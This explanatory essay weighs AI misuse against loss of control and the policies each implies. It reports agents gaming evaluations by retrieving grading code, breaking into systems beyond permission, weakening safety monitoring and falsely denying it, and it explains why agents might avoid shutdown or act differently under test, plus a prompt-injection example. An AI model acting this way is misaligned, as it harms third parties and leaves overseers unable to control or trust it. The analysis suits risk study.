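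A delay of six months is still worth having if defenders use it. Gates told *Leading* that the key was for "the good guys" to have better AI than the bad guys. That could work in cybersecurity, because a software company can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. The delay would help defenders less in biology. Researchers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within weeks, but the first members of the public in Britain didn't get one until December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

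### The case for putting loss of control first

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped make modern AI possible, also takes misuse seriously. He chairs the international report that describes the biological risks. But he thinks the worst outcome would be humans permanently losing control of systems more capable than they are.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues trace the danger to AI agents, systems that plan and act to reach a goal. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they train agents on results they can measure. An agent may learn to get good results in ways its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

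Avoiding shutdown and gaining more money and computing power would help an agent with almost any goal. An agent told to increase a company's sales can't sell anything after someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown would serve its goal even though nobody asked for that. Bengio assumes only that the agent plans well and has a goal that conflicts with what people want, not that it hates people or has feelings about its own survival.

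Testing may not catch the problem. If an agent can tell when developers are testing it, good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The 2026 international report noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Competition adds to the danger because a company that stops to investigate may fall behind one that doesn't.

The most important difference between misuse and loss of control is that people might not be able to recover from losing control. A human attacker needs food, money and accomplices, and the police can arrest him. An AI system that could outplan its operators and copy itself to other computers might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. In a Fox News segment on Gates's warning, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies this danger, argued that developers are creating superintelligence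 they can't control (*Bill Gates warns AI could unleash DISEASE, unemployment*). Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the risks, has said an extinction-level event could come within five to twenty years, according to TechSpot.

The argument's weak point is that today's agents are far from the one it describes. An agent that cheats on a task may have no goal beyond that task and may stop when someone revokes its password. The 2026 report concluded that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but couldn't yet cause a loss of control. The experts published it in February, before the year's most serious incidents.

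### What AI agents did in 2026

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' behavior and reasoning that most seemed to be looking for information on how OpenAI would score them.

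OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. A month earlier, one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government learned of this only in September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents.

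On October 20, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on loss of control. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be "benign" persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models after learning that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a UK AI Security Institute test, Osmonbekov reported. By late September, OpenAI had paused training twice in under three months.

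The developers could still stop and correct their agents, so none of these incidents was a full loss of control. The July agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power. But chasing a score by forbidden means is what we would expect at an early stage if Bengio is right. The incidents also weaken Gates's reason for treating the danger as a later problem. Agents have now run commands on computers they had no permission to use and interfered with monitoring, although there is no sign that they resisted being shut down.

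METR's review of Anthropic, published on October 20, is the most useful outside judgment of the current danger. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims it didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

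That kind of reassurance stops being valid as models improve. METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, which Anthropic withheld from the public, suggesting that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. In December the UK AI Security Institute said that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which gives the people monitoring them less to read.

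### Whether the two can be ranked

Gates has the better case about which danger needs attention this month. Attackers are using AI now, and METR thinks current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. But the soonest danger isn't always the one to prepare for first. If the world has two years to prepare for an attack and needs one, but has eight years to learn how to control advanced AI and needs ten, it is already late in working on control.

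Ranking the two dangers by severity depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose misuse has a 1 percent chance each year of killing a billion people, and loss of control has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion. The expected toll is 10 million deaths a year from misuse and 8.3 million from loss of control, so misuse ranks first. If the chance for loss of control is 0.2 percent instead, its expected toll doubles to 16.6 million and the order reverses. No test of a current model can show whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.2 percent. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will put loss of control first even at much lower odds.

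The evidence for misuse and the evidence for loss of control are also more alike than they first seem. AI-assisted crime has many more known victims than runaway agents have, but crime on that scale is far from a billion deaths, so both sides have to extrapolate to the worst outcomes from much smaller events.

If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the same damage and needs the same defenses whether a criminal ordered the break-in, which is misuse, or the agent did it to finish a task for a company, which is a failure of control. Some cases are both. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that a company's agent reads them and sends him the company's files.

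Misuse could even cause a wider loss of control. Bengio has warned that someone might deliberately give a powerful agent a destructive goal and let it run. That person might then be unable to stop it. Better control of AI wouldn't prevent this if the person controlling it wanted the destruction.

### What each ranking means for policy

People who disagree about the ranking can support many of the same rules, but they would write them differently:

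| Policy | If misuse comes first | If loss of control comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Check customers and block dangerous requests | Limit what agents can reach, even inside the developer's own network |
| Testing | Measure how much a model helps an unskilled attacker | Check whether agents deceive testers, disable monitoring or resist shutdown |
| Open weights | Withhold dangerous models whose safeguards users can remove | Withhold models that could operate and spread without supervision |
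| Liability | Charge developers for criminal use they should have foreseen | Charge developers and operators for harm their agents do unprompted |

Anthropic limits access to its current models to reduce misuse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations must apply to use Mythos. This keeps the more dangerous version away from most criminals, but an approved customer's agent could still exceed its instructions.

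Gates wants developers to keep records that let the authorities see how people use their models. He argues that a kill switch alone won't stop an attack because somebody has to notice it first. The same records could reveal an agent's unauthorized actions, so they would help with both misuse and loss of control. But the October cases show that a developer would have to store the records where its agents can't alter them.

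Gates told CNN in August that the criteria for reviewing AI models were "really completely missing", as quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, developers can submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Gates told GeekWire that he couldn't see what threshold officials were testing for or what they would do if a model crossed it. He also thinks the government lacks the kind of expertise in AI that it built up in nuclear weapons, because private companies developed AI.

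Testing a model just before release suits misuse better, since most attackers can't use the model until then. For loss of control, the test can come too late. The July break-in happened during OpenAI's own evaluation, so a government worried about such cases would also have to inspect how developers train and test models internally.

Putting misuse first has the most drastic consequences for open-weight models. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Gates told GeekWire that monitoring should be mandatory for free models too, and that rules should stop a company from copying a model and removing the monitoring. Preventing such removal is close to impossible when the user owns the computer that runs the model, which may be why his December letter asked for a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in such forms.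 An American ban wouldn't bind Moonshot, so its effect would depend on the international agreements Gates also wants.

People who worry more about loss of control face a harder choice over open-weight models. Nobody could switch off every copy of a dangerous one. But outside researchers need to study a model's internal workings to find out why it misbehaves, and open weights let them do so without the developer's permission. Giving approved researchers access on secure computers would preserve some of that benefit, though the developer or a regulator would then decide who gets access.

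Liability is easier to apply when an agent acts unprompted than when a criminal misuses a model, because in a misuse case the developer can blame the criminal, and a court has to decide whether the company should have foreseen the crime. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The news site Transformer reported in December that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

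Lawsuits could give developers good reason to prevent harm on the scale of the Medicare breach, but they can't do the same for the disasters that Gates and Bengio fear most. Even at $1 million a life, damages for a billion deaths would come to $1 quadrillion, about eight times the world's yearly output. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful. Governments that want to prevent such disasters have to require precautions before anyone is hurt.
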